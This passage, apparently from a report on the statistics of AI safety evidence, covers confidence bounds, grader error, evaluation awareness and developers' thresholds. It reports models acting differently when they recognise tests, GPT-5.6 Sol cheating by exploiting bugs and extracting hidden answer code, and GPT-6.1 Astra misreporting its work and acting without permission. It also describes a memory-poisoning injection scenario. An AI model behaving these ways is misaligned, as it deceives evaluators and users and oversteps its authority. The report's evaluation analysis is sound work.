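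An effect in this direction makes a failure weaker evidence that a system is unsafe. If confusion about the test makes a safe system fail 20% of the time, and an unsafe system fails 40% of the time, a failure lowers belief in safety from 50% to only 33%, compared with 2% in the earlier example.

Other researchers have edited the models' reasoning directly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Schoen and colleagues changed how often models acted covertly by adding or removing statements about being tested. Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. But a model may still recognise a test after the statement is removed, so a small effect doesn't show that recognition is harmless.

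A developer therefore has to measure the effect for its own model and test. Anthropic has published part of this for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reviewer can't tell whether to give less weight to the passes or to the failures.

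Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its results. This is useful, but it doesn't fix a test that the model has recognised as a test. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation, which left the alignment claim unresolved rather than refuted.

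### When the scoring rule decides the status

Even a representative test that the model doesn't recognise can give different results depending on how the testers score it. METR (2026), which independently tests frontier models, had this problem in June when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete half the time.

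GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR normally scores cheating attempts as failures, and doing so gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Scoring them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

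Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the higher figure at nearly seven working weeks and the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an enormous margin of error because METR then had no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

Suppose a developer had claimed, before testing, that the model's time horizon was at most 50 hours. METR set no such threshold, but applying one to its figures gives three different statuses:

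| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | Status of the 50-hour claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Supported |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Unresolved |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Refuted, if the estimate is reliable |

METR considers none of the three figures robust, and 270 hours is far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably. An accurate status would therefore be "unresolved". METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, but it based this conclusion on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

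A developer needs to fix both the threshold and the scoring rule in advance. The right rule depends on the claim. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for comparing models, but it favours a developer who is arguing that its model can't do a task, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve it without cheating. If the claim is that the model follows the rules, each cheating attempt is evidence against it, whatever the model's time horizon.

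### Which system did the testers test?

METR believes that the prompts in its testing software and the exact wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The cheating rate is therefore a property of the model in a particular setup, and the same is true of most safety results.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, explain that test results support a claim about a system in use only as far as the system tested, the test conditions, the sample of points and the measures all correspond to reality. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices, identified eight assumptions behind those practices, and concluded that AI agents weaken all eight.

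A test can examine the model, the agent built around it, or the deployed system, which includes other agents and the people operating them. Each level adds behaviour that tests of the previous one can miss. An agent with a memory can also change its behaviour without an update. If a coding agent keeps notes about a company's code, a hostile instruction could enter those notes on Monday and take effect on Thursday. A test that starts every run with an empty memory would never find this.

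Srivastava recommends that the developer record the exact configuration behind each piece of evidence, including the agent's memory and monitoring. For a claim about safeguards, that configuration should match the one in use. For an inability claim, testers should use a configuration at least as capable as any that a plausible attacker could assemble, because attackers can build their own tools around a model.

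### Who produced the evidence?

A team that wants to release a system may choose tests that an unsafe system would also pass, even without meaning to. R-BED therefore records how independent the testers were, on a scale of four levels:

- I0: the team that builds or operates the system assessed it.
- I1: a separate team in the same reporting line did so.
- I2: an independent part of the organisation, with its own reporting line, did so.
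- I3: an outside party with no commercial dependence on the outcome did so.

R-BED does not accept evidence from level I0 alone for severe or irreversible harms. Evidence from a higher level can still be wrong, since outsiders can also write bad tests. Independent testers may find failures that self-assessment misses, but Srivastava lists this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

The scale also leaves out the evaluator's freedom to publish. METR is an outside party, but it tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

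### When does a safeguard count?

R-BED uses a separate scale for how much a developer has shown about a safeguard, and each level requires the ones below it. For the coding agent, suppose the developer has reviewed the permission check's design but not the monitor's.

| Level | What the developer must show | Permission check | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, present | The safeguard exists and is on record | Yes | Yes |
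| L1, designed | A review found that it works outside the model's judgement, that the model can't get around it, and that it fails safely | Yes | No |
| L2, observed | Its measured effectiveness meets thresholds fixed in advance, after allowing for statistical uncertainty | No | No |
| L3, verified | An I2 or I3 party has verified the evidence of effectiveness | No | No |

The permission check stays at L1 even though it refused all 12 forbidden commands, because 12 attempts are very few and the developer set a 1% threshold for the whole agent but none for the check itself. If a successful injection could irreversibly leak customers' data, R-BED requires at least L2 before the case can rely on the check, and L3 is the expected level.

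Human approval has to meet a similar standard. Srivastava counts it as a safeguard only after someone has planted errors and measured how many the reviewers catch at a realistic workload. Reviewers must also be able to block or reverse an action.

To raise the permission check to L2, the developer should set a threshold for it and then send it forbidden commands directly instead of waiting for injection tests to produce them.

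## How many clean tests are enough to call a dimension evidenced?

If the threshold is a 1% failure rate, a developer needs 299 independent clean tests to support a claim at 95% confidence. The coding agent's prompt injection claim passes with 300. The harmful requests claim also passes, despite three failures, but the unauthorised actions claim falls short because it has only 100 clean tests. These results assume independent tests, a reliable grader and test cases that resemble real use. The injection claim has a margin of one test, so it would no longer pass if any of these assumptions were even slightly wrong.

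### The four claim statuses

Srivastava gives each claim exactly one of four statuses:

- Supported: adequate evidence backs the claim, but only for the versions, conditions and period that the tests covered.
- Refuted: sound evidence shows that the system violated something the claim requires.
- Unresolved: the evidence is too thin, too narrow or too uncertain to settle the claim. This does not mean that the system is safe.
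- Not applicable: the developer has written down why the claim doesn't apply, and a reviewer can check the reason.

A claim about a rate is supported only if the upper confidence bound is at or below the threshold. If the bound is higher, the claim is unresolved, however good the observed rate looks. The developer sets the threshold from its tolerance for risk before testing. Otherwise, it could see no failures in 100 tests, set the threshold at 3%, and pass.

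Srivastava doesn't say exactly when a rate claim is refuted. A matching rule would require the lower confidence bound to be above the threshold. For example, the model followed 12 of the 300 hidden instructions before the permission check stopped it. The lower bound is about 2.3%, which would refute a claim that the model alone follows at most 1%. A single violation refutes a claim that something never happens.

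### Where the 299 comes from

If the agent's true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance that all n tests are clean is (1 − p)^n. With a true rate of 2%, 300 tests would all be clean only 0.2% of the time. With a rate of 0.5%, they would all be clean 22% of the time. So 300 clean tests are good evidence against a rate of 2%, but not against 0.5%.

The upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 1 − c, where c is the confidence level:

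(1 − p)^n = 1 − c

p = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

For 300 clean tests at 95% confidence, this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. Solving for n instead gives the number of clean tests required:

| Threshold | Clean tests needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A quick approximation for the bound is 3 divided by the number of clean tests.

When there are failures, the bound is the rate at which the chance of seeing that many failures or fewer drops to 5%. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound. It gives the coding agent these statuses:

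| Risk dimension | Failures | Upper bound | Status at a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 3 in 1,000 | 0.77% | Supported |
| Prompt injection | 0 in 300 | 0.99% | Supported |
| Unauthorised actions | 0 in 100 | 2.95% | Unresolved |

Each dimension needs only one claim, so harmful requests and prompt injection count as evidenced, but unauthorised actions does not. The dimension with the most failures has the lowest bound because it has the most tests.

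The 95% confidence level means that a system with a true failure rate above 0.99% would produce 300 clean tests less than 5% of the time. The probability that this agent's rate is below 0.99% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before testing.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) applies the same rule to false alarms in an AI evaluation method. The method raised no false alarms on 20 components that should have produced no signal, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. This passed because the tolerance, also fixed beforehand, was 20%. With a 10% tolerance, the same result would have been unresolved.

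The developer must also decide in advance whether the bound is one-sided or two-sided. The formula above is one-sided because the claim sets only an upper limit. A two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which raises the injection bound to 1.22% and makes the claim unresolved. Srivastava uses one-sided bounds for the trial counts but two-sided intervals in the refund example. There, the server's check first stopped all 25 forced refunds, which gave an upper bound of 13.7%, above the 10% threshold. The claim stayed unresolved until the retest with 60 attempts lowered the bound to 6.0%.

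### What a failure costs

The unauthorised actions claim needs 199 more clean tests. If one of them fails, the developer needs 473 tests in total. Two failures raise the total to 628, and three raise it to 773. The agent could have obeyed at most four of the 1,000 harmful requests and still passed. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests systems trained by reinforcement learning, reports that the required number of tests grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the threshold. It suggests adding tests only while early results leave a realistic chance of passing.

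Adding tests in response to results can make the stated confidence wrong. Suppose the developer runs 299 tests and passes the agent if they are all clean. If there is exactly one failure, the developer continues to 473 tests and passes the agent if there are no more failures. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 1% now has two chances to pass, and passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The developer can avoid this by fixing the total number of tests before seeing any results, or by using an "anytime-valid" bound, which stays correct no matter when testing stops.

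*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses an anytime-valid bound for a different quantity, the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure testers have not yet seen. The researchers simulated 1,000 evaluations, each drawing 3,000 sessions from a set of 4,961 records. Because they knew the whole set, they could calculate the true chance and compare it with the bound. Such a bound would help the coding agent's developer judge whether its list of failures is missing a common kind of failure, but only for uses that resemble the sampled sessions.

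Showing that a new version is safer takes more tests than showing that one version meets a threshold. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a developer needs about 3,679 prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Readers often can't check such calculations. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both the exact number of failures and the exact number of tests.

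### Holding three claims at once

Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. With three claims, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 15%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% among the three, so each bound has to hold at 98.33% confidence. It works whether or not the three sets of results are related.

This raises the injection bound to 1.36%, so the claim becomes unresolved. The developer would need 408 clean tests instead of 299. The bound for harmful requests rises to 0.93% and still passes.

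The developer needs the correction if it publishes three statuses and wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly marking any of them as supported. It can skip the correction if it only wants to limit the chance of releasing an agent that breaks a threshold, and it releases the agent only if all three claims pass. An agent that breaks a threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that threshold, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing all three tests.

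### Three hundred tests or thirty?

Suppose the developer made the 300 injections by writing 30 templates and paraphrasing each one ten times. If the agent resists one version of an instruction, it will probably resist the other nine, so the paraphrases provide less information than new attacks would. The usual correction for the effective number of tests is:

effective tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

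m is the number of paraphrases per template, and ρ measures how strongly results within a template agree, from 0 to 1. If paraphrases of the same template always give the same result, ρ is 1, the effective number is 30, and the upper bound is 9.5%. Even a ρ of 0.1 lowers the effective number to 158 and raises the bound to 1.9%.

Kaur warns that putting an effective number of tests into the exact formula gives only an approximation, and recommends also reporting the ordinary bound and one from a model that represents the groups directly. One such model is the beta-binomial, in which each template has its own failure rate. For ρ = 0.1, it gives a bound of about 1.4%, which is lower than 1.9% but still above the threshold.

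A perfect record can't show how large ρ is, because there are no failures to check for clustering. The 12 instructions that the model followed before the permission check stopped them do give the developer a clue. If they all came from two templates, results within a template are probably strongly correlated. If they came from 12 different templates, the 300 tests are probably closer to independent.

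Sampling several responses to the same prompt creates a similar problem. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Testers sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card didn't report how many of those were harmful. A reader can estimate how many prompts sometimes produce a harmful response, but not how many of the responses users receive are harmful.

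### When the grader misses failures

A clean test means only that the grader found no failure. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, the calculated bound must be divided by 0.8. This raises the injection bound from 0.99% to 1.24%, and the developer then needs 373 clean tests to pass.

The grader's miss rate is also an estimate. Suppose the testers plant 50 failures and the grader finds 40. At 95% confidence, it could be finding as few as 68% of failures, which raises the injection bound to about 1.5%. That figure combines two 95% bounds, so its overall confidence level is only guaranteed to be at least 90%.

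Grader error matters more when it is easier to run many tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that faster computers had made very large simulated tests feasible, and that doubts about the test software and how its results are judged could then become the main limit. A coding agent's developer could generate a million injections overnight, but if the grader never recognises one type of successful attack, it will record those attacks as clean results however many tests the developer runs.

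The effects also add up:

| Assumption | Harmful requests | Prompt injection | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim separate, perfect grader | 0.77% | 0.99% | 2.95% |
| All three claims held jointly at 95% | 0.93% | 1.36% | 4.01% |
| Grader misses one failure in five | 0.97% | 1.24% | 3.69% |
| Both corrections | 1.16% | 1.69% | 5.01% |

With both corrections, no dimension is evidenced at the 1% threshold.

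### Attackers don't choose at random

The bound applies to new cases drawn from the same source as the tests, but an attacker doesn't draw cases at random. If one hidden instruction in 500 gets through, an attacker who finds it can use it every time, and the success rate in real attacks could approach 100%. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result sets no limit on failures in use unless there is some reason to think the test inputs resemble real ones.

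Kaur compared the prompts in two well-known safety test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the user queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show whether the test prompts resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

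Testers can instead attack adaptively, changing each attempt in response to the last. The attempts are then no longer independent, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred probes. A second trial means starting again with a different expert or random seed and no shared information. By the earlier formula, testers would need 29 clean campaigns to show that such campaigns succeed at most 10% of the time.

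A single campaign can still be strong evidence if it distinguishes well between safe and unsafe models. In one of Kaur's examples, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so one clean campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. It would take about 4,400 clean fixed prompts to get the same effect if an unsafe model failed on 0.1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.05%. The campaign's advantage nearly disappears if it also breaks 85% of safe models. It is hard to measure how often a campaign breaks safe models, because testers need a model they already know is safe.

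### Catastrophes too rare to test for

The number of tests required grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated the testing time for a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such a system would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so observing one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

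Engineers can't avoid this by extrapolating from the bugs they have already fixed. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from six programs and estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program.

Redundancy doesn't solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli consider three separately written versions of a program that run once per second and vote on each output. Each version fails once in a million runs. The chance of a system failure in an hour is about 1 in 100 million if the versions fail independently, but could be as high as about 1 in 100 if they don't. To demonstrate independence, testers would have to measure how often the versions fail together, which is as rare as the system failure they were trying to avoid measuring. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs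 and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. The coding agent's developer would have the same difficulty showing that the model, permission check and monitor almost never fail together.

The same limit applies to predicting how long a clean record will last. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that someone with no prior knowledge who has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only even odds of running another 1,000 hours without failure. Similarly, 300 clean injection tests give roughly even odds that the next 300 will all be clean.

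The limits discussed for frontier AI can be just as strict. To support Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of 1 in 10 million per year by observation alone, a developer would need about 30 million independent years of operation without a catastrophe. Test prompts are faster to run, but a model that causes harm once in 100,000 prompts still has a 37% chance of producing no harm in 100,000 tests. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger test sets.

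There is no fixed failure rate below which testing stops being useful. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available, and that readers had wrongly attributed a fixed limit to them. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard for safety-related systems, IEC 61508, recommends probabilistic testing but accepts that it is very difficult to demonstrate extremely high reliability this way.

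### What prior evidence can add

Developers usually know something about a system before they test it. A Bayesian assessor represents this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But nobody can justify a complete distribution. An assessor might have grounds for 90% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%, but not for saying how that 90% is spread between 0 and 0.1%.

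Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the partial statement. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that it considers every prior consistent with what the assessor has said and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the rate is at most ε, and the threshold is b. The worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε and everything else just above b, where an unacceptable system is most likely to pass. After n independent clean tests, confidence that the rate is at most b is therefore at least:

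θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

With ε at 0.1% and b at 1%, the number of clean tests needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on the starting belief:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.1% | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 70% | 232 |
| 90% | 83 |

An assessor who starts at 90% could therefore accept the unauthorised actions claim after its 100 clean tests, while one who starts at 50% would need more than the original 299. The Bayesian rule uses a different kind of confidence from the earlier bound, so the developer would have to choose the rule before testing.

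The 90% also needs supporting evidence. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, list successful operation elsewhere, detailed analysis of parts of the code, and the quality of the development process. Littlewood and Strigini show that a good process record may add little: if a company's last five products all met their reliability requirement, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is 6/7, or about 86%. Even that figure assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, which is doubtful for a language model with different abilities.

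The method is also conservative only for the question it is used to answer. Salako and Muhammad point out that the worst prior for bounding the failure rate differs from the worst prior for predicting whether the next thousand uses will be clean. Its other assumptions, such as independence between tests, are not necessarily conservative either. Salako and Zhao find that if tests may be correlated, a long clean record can eventually reduce confidence in a system.

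A simplified case with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that an agent fails independently in 0.1% of tasks, and gives the remaining 10% to the possibility that it fails every task under 5% of server settings and none under the rest. If the developer runs 3,000 tests under one setting, the chance of a clean record is only 5% under the first explanation but 95% under the second. A clean record therefore reduces the assessor's confidence in the first explanation from 90% to 32%. The developer would learn more from a few tests under each of many settings.

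Prior evidence is most useful for components simple enough to analyse. The permission check is an ordinary program, and a careful review might make an assessor 80% confident that it will never let a forbidden command through. If it then refuses 300 independent forbidden commands, the assessor can be at least 98.8% confident that it fails at most 1% of the time. But the assessor may still be only 80% confident that it never fails, because 300 tests can't distinguish a perfect check from one that fails once in a billion commands.

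## What bars do developers, regulators and standards set in practice?

The coding agent's developer set a bar of a 1% failure rate before it started testing. Few bars in frontier AI are numbers set in advance. Most describe something a model must not be able to do, and the developer's own staff judge whether the test results fit the description.

### Capability levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels in each area the company tracks. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented new ones. Reaching either level doesn't by itself stop a release, but it means OpenAI must also meet a bar for safeguards. At High, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model. At Critical, it must also have them during development, even if it has no plans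 to deploy the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

OpenAI doesn't define "sufficiently" with a number, and it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risk landscape has really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that overall risk wouldn't rise meaningfully. Because the requirements aren't fully fixed before testing, a safety case should record which version it used.

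Anthropic also uses levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with making new ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, because it differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Those weaknesses limit how well the model can replace scarce human experts.

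Comparing a model with its predecessor saves work, but small differences between successive models can add up to a large one. The argument is more reliable if testers also check each model for the disqualifying weaknesses, as Anthropic reports doing here.

For AI research, Anthropic uses something closer to a number. It asks whether AI has caused a sustained twofold acceleration in the pace of development, and reports that its internal measures don't show one for Opus 5.5. "Caused" is the hard part. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's evaluations of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes a capability index that had started to rise between 1.86 and 4.28 times as fast, depending on the date chosen as the turning point. Most of that range is above two. Anthropic still concluded that AI had not caused the acceleration, for four reasons:

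- It could trace the gains to advances made by human researchers.
- The index reflected models that came before Mythos Preview, so it couldn't show the effect of Mythos Preview itself.
- A roughly fourfold gain in staff productivity doesn't produce fourfold progress.
- Early claims of large gains from AI had not held up when staff investigated them.

The third reason is plausible, since programmers who write code four times as fast may still have to wait for the same computers. The second is a problem for the bar, because if a model's effect on research appears only in later models, the index can't show that the model crossed the bar until after Anthropic has used it.

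Anthropic adds that external testing of Opus 5.5 was consistent with its conclusion. METR (2026) did some of that testing, using five tasks and 10 business days of access to the model. It asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any specific Anthropic threshold. Its result is evidence for a related claim, and connecting the two claims still requires an argument that "dramatically" and "twofold" mean the same thing.

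### Rates, tiers and margins

In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biological and chemical weapons. It also required a lying rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they believe.

Bars like these are easy to check, but not necessarily strict. A model that lied in 49% of cases would pass the second one. The result can also depend on whether the developer uses the observed rate or the upper confidence bound. If a model answers 3 of 100 restricted queries, the observed rate is 3%, which is under the 5% limit, but the upper confidence bound is 7.6%, which is over it.

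Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, each developer defines its own tiers of risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, although a developer may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be a level that the model has not yet reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later changes to the model and safeguards that work less well than expected. Each developer chooses the size of its margin, so two developers could follow the Code and reach different decisions about the same model.

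Safety margins have drawbacks. Anthropic chose a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) for Opus 5.5 while it worked to reduce its classifiers' false-positive rate. Until that rate falls, the safeguards will presumably block more harmless requests.

Laws also set thresholds for which models they cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies above 10^26. Neither threshold measures whether a particular model is safe.

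Definitions of harm differ too. OpenAI acknowledges that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the framework it wrote for legal compliance. California's definition covers an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. An incident that killed 200 people would meet California's definition but not the Preparedness Framework's, so anyone claiming "no catastrophic risk" needs to state which definition they are using.

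### Rigour that rises with the risk

Older safety standards limit how often a safety function may fail and specify how carefully engineers must build and check it. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers work out how much the function must reduce the risk, which determines its level.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for a function used rarely | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function in constant use |
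|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

Butler and Finelli showed that testing alone can't demonstrate the rates at the bottom of the table. For software, the standard therefore relies heavily on methods. It recommends formal, mathematical specification of software requirements at SIL 2 and SIL 3, and highly recommends it at SIL 4.

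ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, rates each hazard on how badly someone could be hurt, how often the car is in a situation where this could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. Together, the ratings give the hazard a level from A to D, or no special level if it is minor. A hazard gets a D only if it has the worst rating on all three, and improving any one rating by a step lowers the level to C. At D, the standard highly recommends tests showing that each condition in a software decision can change the outcome on its own.

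The coding agent's developer set the same threshold for all three risk dimensions, even though a password leak, unlike a bad edit, cannot be undone. Under a scheme like ISO 26262, claims about leaks would need a stricter threshold and stronger evidence.

Frontier AI has no settled equivalent. OpenAI's levels define when safeguards are necessary, but not how many tests, or which kinds, would show that the safeguards work. Srivastava's R-BED procedure requires stronger evidence where harm would be severe or irreversible, but it is still untested. The older lists of methods would also be hard to copy, because many of the methods assume a full specification, which engineers can write for the agent's permission check but not for the language model.

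### Who has to prove what?

When a claim stays unresolved, the burden of proof determines the decision. One rule treats a system as dangerous only when evidence shows that it is, so with a 1% threshold it rejects the coding agent only if the lower confidence bound on its results is above 1%. The opposite rule treats a system as dangerous until evidence rules that out, so it accepts the agent only if the upper bound is at or below 1%.

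| Result | Lower bound | Upper bound | Danger must be shown | Danger must be ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed 3 of 1,000 harmful requests | 0.08% | 0.77% | Accept | Accept |
| Exceeded permissions in 0 of 100 tasks | 0% | 2.95% | Accept | Reject |
| Model alone followed 12 of 300 injections | 2.3% | 6.4% | Reject | Reject |

The rules give different results only in the second row, where there are too few tests. Under the first rule, a developer benefits from testing less, because a small test rarely shows that anything is dangerous. The second rule gives it a reason to test more. This is one argument for placing the burden on the developer, as Buhl and colleagues do.

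OpenAI applied the stricter rule to GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. Reuters reported, in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, that the company "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. If OpenAI had waited for proof that Astra reached Critical, the same evidence would have left the model below that level, and the framework would not yet have required safeguards during development.

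OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Two days later, it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. The August status was weaker but came with a pause, while the September status came with a release. This is consistent with the framework, because the level determines which safeguards OpenAI needs, and the release depends on whether it has them. Someone who saw only the word "Critical" on a dashboard would probably guess wrong about whether OpenAI went on to release the model.

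A drawback of the stricter rule is that developers will find it harder to rule anything out as models improve and become better at recognising tests. A model with a proven ability and a model with inadequate tests could then both get the label "Critical", although the first needs stronger safeguards and the second may only need better tests. A developer can avoid this confusion by recording the claim as unresolved and stating separately that it is acting as if the danger were real.

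Anthropic's "treat as having CB-1 capabilities" is worded this way. But in rejecting CB-2, Anthropic claims that the model lacks an ability, and that claim depends on good elicitation.

### The bar that GPT-6.1 Astra missed

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had regressed from GPT-6 Astra on deception and on what OpenAI calls scope authorisation. The model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. The scope authorisation problem was that it would continue with a task without asking for permission, and at times used external tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

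That account names the behaviours and the direction of change but gives no scores, test counts or threshold, so an outsider can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short or whether slightly better results would have been enough to pass. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra suggests a relative bar, under which a new model must not behave worse than the last one, but OpenAI may also have had an absolute limit in mind. The Preparedness Framework does little to clarify the bar, because deception is not one of its tracked areas and so has no High or Critical level.

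This may not have been a safety bar. Mowshowitz reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision on television as part of the normal course of business, made because the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI also hopes to train later models from the same base.

A relative bar is useful when nobody knows what rate of deception would be acceptable. But a new model can pass by behaving as badly as the previous one, and small regressions are difficult to detect. Suppose the coding agent's next version exceeds its permissions in 3 of 100 tasks, compared with none in 100 for the current version. If the two versions were equally reliable and had three failures between them, all three would come from the new version about 12% of the time. The developer has to decide in advance whether that is enough evidence to cancel a release.

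### From a tolerable harm to a test threshold

Neither a capability level nor a relative bar states how much harm is acceptable. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that developers' frameworks set thresholds for capabilities, which are only a source of risk, and not for the risk itself. They contrast this with aviation, where US rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Their organisation, SaferAI, proposes a method for getting from a test result to an amount of harm in six steps:

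1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Divide each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage of the attack, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate the factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as benchmark scores, that reveal how much an AI model could help.
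5. Ask experts how each factor would change at a given score.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation to get a range of possible annual harm.

A hypothetical attack shows how the steps produce a threshold. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, and each success costs the victims $1 million. The attack has four stages, which succeed 50%, 40%, 10% and 50% of the time if the previous stages have succeeded. Multiplying these gives the whole attack a 1% chance of success, so the 1,000 attempts lead to 10 successes and $10 million in damage a year.

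The third stage is the bottleneck. If an AI model raised that stage's chance of success from 10% to 30%, expected damage would triple to $30 million. If society would tolerate at most $20 million, the model could raise the stage's chance of success to no more than 20%. The test threshold would be the benchmark score at which experts expect it to reach 20%. A model that helped with two stages could exceed the damage limit with a lower score on each, and separate thresholds for each ability would miss this.

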